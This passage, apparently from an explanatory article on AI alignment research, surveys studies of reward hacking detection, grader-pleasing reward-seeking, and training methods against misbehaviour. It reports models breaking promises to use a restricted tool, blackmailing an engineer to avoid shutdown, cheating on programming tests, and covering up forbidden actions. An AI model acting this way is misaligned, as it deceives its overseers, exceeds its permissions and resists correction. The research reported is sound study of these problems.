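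The distance also serves as a warning during training. Assuming that ordinary representations follow a multidimensional bell curve, Miao and colleagues calculate how rare each distance should be and flag responses further out than about 99% of ordinary ones. With a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Developers could use such a rise as a signal to stop.

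### The lowest score in a whole set of reward models

Miao and colleagues also derive the penalty from a cautious choice among reward models. This gives it a closer connection to version spaces than an ensemble of five networks has:

- Assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, r = θ · h, where h lists the features and θ their weights.
- The comparisons give a best estimate of the weights, θ̂, and leave a set of other plausible weights around it. This set contains every θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) is at most some number B.
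- Replacing θ̂ with another θ changes the score by (θ − θ̂) · h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can lower the score by at most √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h), and some θ in the set lowers it by exactly that much.
- The lowest plausible score is therefore θ̂ · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h).

If the features average to zero, the last term is the distance penalty with γ = √B. In effect, the formula gives the lowest score in an infinite ensemble without training any of its members. But the derivation assumes that the features are fixed, that the true weights are in the set, and that the compared responses come from the fine-tuned model.

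The penalty cannot detect a bad response that looks typical. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives a dangerous dose. If the compressed representation leaves out the difference, both answers have the same distance, and every set of weights gives them the same score, so being cautious about the weights cannot separate them.

The method also depends on its compression step, because unusual responses in a standard reward model's representation were not reliably cases of reward hacking. The penalty can discourage improvements if an answer is unusual because it is better than anything the fine-tuned model normally writes.

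Other detectors also have trouble with faults that don't show on the surface. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found that language models were significantly worse at detecting reward hacks in coding transcripts when they had to understand the code's purpose and not just its form.

### Learning from wrong solutions

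When developers fine-tune models on worked solutions, they often discard those with a wrong final answer first. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of keeping the incorrect solutions. They used one language model to write solutions to maths problems, then fine-tuned other models on the correct solutions, the incorrect ones or both. The next table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

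| Training data | Maths | General reasoning | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

The incorrect solutions were as useful as the correct ones for maths and much more useful for general reasoning. After training on maths, all five language models in the study did better on general reasoning with the incorrect solutions, by about 12 points on average.

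The models learned to imitate these incorrect solutions just as they imitated the correct ones. The solutions were never labelled as wrong during training, so they were not negative examples in the classical sense. A solution can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer. Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety, since the incorrect solutions followed more diverse patterns and the models overfitted them less. The incorrect solutions may also have come from harder problems, which could explain part of the difference.

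The benefit was less consistent when the training questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Incorrect solutions then improved Qwen2.5-7B's maths score by 3.6 points more than correct ones did, but they were a point worse for the 14-billion-parameter version and made no difference for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Varied examples can help a model to reason in new areas even if some of the answers are wrong, but this applies only partly to learning a goal. A model that imitates unlabelled failures cannot learn from them what to avoid, and would learn to reproduce them.

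### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

In CoinRun, designers could separate two goals by moving the coin in a few training levels. A language model can learn a substitute goal that is harder to separate from the intended one. It may learn to do whatever earns reward from the *grader*, the process that scores its outputs during training. If the grader rewards what users want, this goal leads to the same behaviour as serving the user. Adding training examples doesn't separate the two goals, because the grader scores the new examples too, so "do what the grader rewards" still fits all of them.

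Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test that separates the two goals. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they change those beliefs:

1. Generate articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
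2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and about zero for one that ignores both.

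The longer paper by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why the two preferences described in the documents have to conflict. When the documents in preliminary tests described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's preferred style might have been trying to serve the user. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise this as a test.

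They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each model had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

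The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. In the documents, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership. The next table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
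|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It broke its promise 9% of the time when the documents described one grader preference, and nearly every time when they described the opposite preference. The 9% rate alone would look reassuring in an ordinary honesty test.

The gap is more informative than the individual percentages. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents drew attention to honesty. They limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

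This test is meant to find a case where two goals lead to different behaviour, like a day on which the surviving EnjoySport rules disagree. But training on that case may not correct the model's goal, because the grader would score it too, and the model might learn only that the grader rewards honesty there.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

Developers face a related problem when a model fails a safety test. If they train it on similar cases, it may pass the test without behaving better in other situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preventing this in Claude, Anthropic's model.

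They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which an AI did not take the unethical option. For a second version, they told the model writing the responses to think about values such as openness and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choice. In a third dataset, a user, not the AI, faced a difficult ethical choice and asked Claude for advice.

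| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

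All the transcripts about similar dilemmas showed good behaviour, but those with more ethical reasoning were much more effective. The advice data worked as well as a set of similar dilemmas 28 times its size. It also improved Claude's results on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, while training on similar dilemmas did not. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training on data that resembles a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

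A narrow rule would explain this pattern. "Refuse the unethical option in stories like these" fits the transcripts as well as "act ethically" does, but it doesn't affect behaviour in other kinds of situations. Such a narrow rule doesn't fit advice about varied human dilemmas. This explanation is an interpretation, because the experiment measured the model's behaviour, not which rule it had learned.

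Response quality also mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to agree more closely with its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

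In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behaved well. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. In a separate comparison, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

### Can written rules supply the missing bias?

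Mitchell showed that examples alone provide no basis for classifying new cases, so the learner also needs a bias. The constitution documents suggest that developers can supply part of this bias in writing. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly by keeping the examples the same and changing only the written explanation.

Li and colleagues trained two copies of a language model on different sets of documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents explained these preferences by the value of affordable products, and the other by attachment to American culture. The copy trained on the first set went on to favour cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the other expressed more pro-American views on political questions.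 The conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one the model generalised.

The method also worked on fictional dilemmas like those in Kutasov and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues wrote principles about self-preservation, trained two models on documents about them, then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations that followed the principles. One model's rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5%, and the other's from 54% to 7%. When the models were fine-tuned on conversations with written reasoning but not trained on the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data of this kind, the second model did about as well without the documents.

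A written rule can still allow a wrong interpretation. When the documents stated rules without explaining them, one model misused its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Pretraining makes short rules more useful. The training text describes botulinum, ricin and radioactive iodine, so a language model can apply the rule "the burrito must be safe to eat" to poisons that nobody listed. But a model that can identify a poison won't necessarily avoid it.

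Pretraining can also introduce an unwanted bias. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Both this result and the benefit of training on stories about well-behaved AIs support their explanation, though they still don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

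A more recent assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

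Lindsey's assessment is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results. Kutasov and colleagues compared methods on the same tests, so their experiments give better evidence about which kinds of training generalise further. But they used mainly older models and a limited set of situations, and a model that has nearly stopped misbehaving in fictional dilemmas can still fail in situations the tests don't cover. Lindsey's assessment is therefore more relevant to how reliable current alignment training is in practice. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its grader when training rewards it for this.
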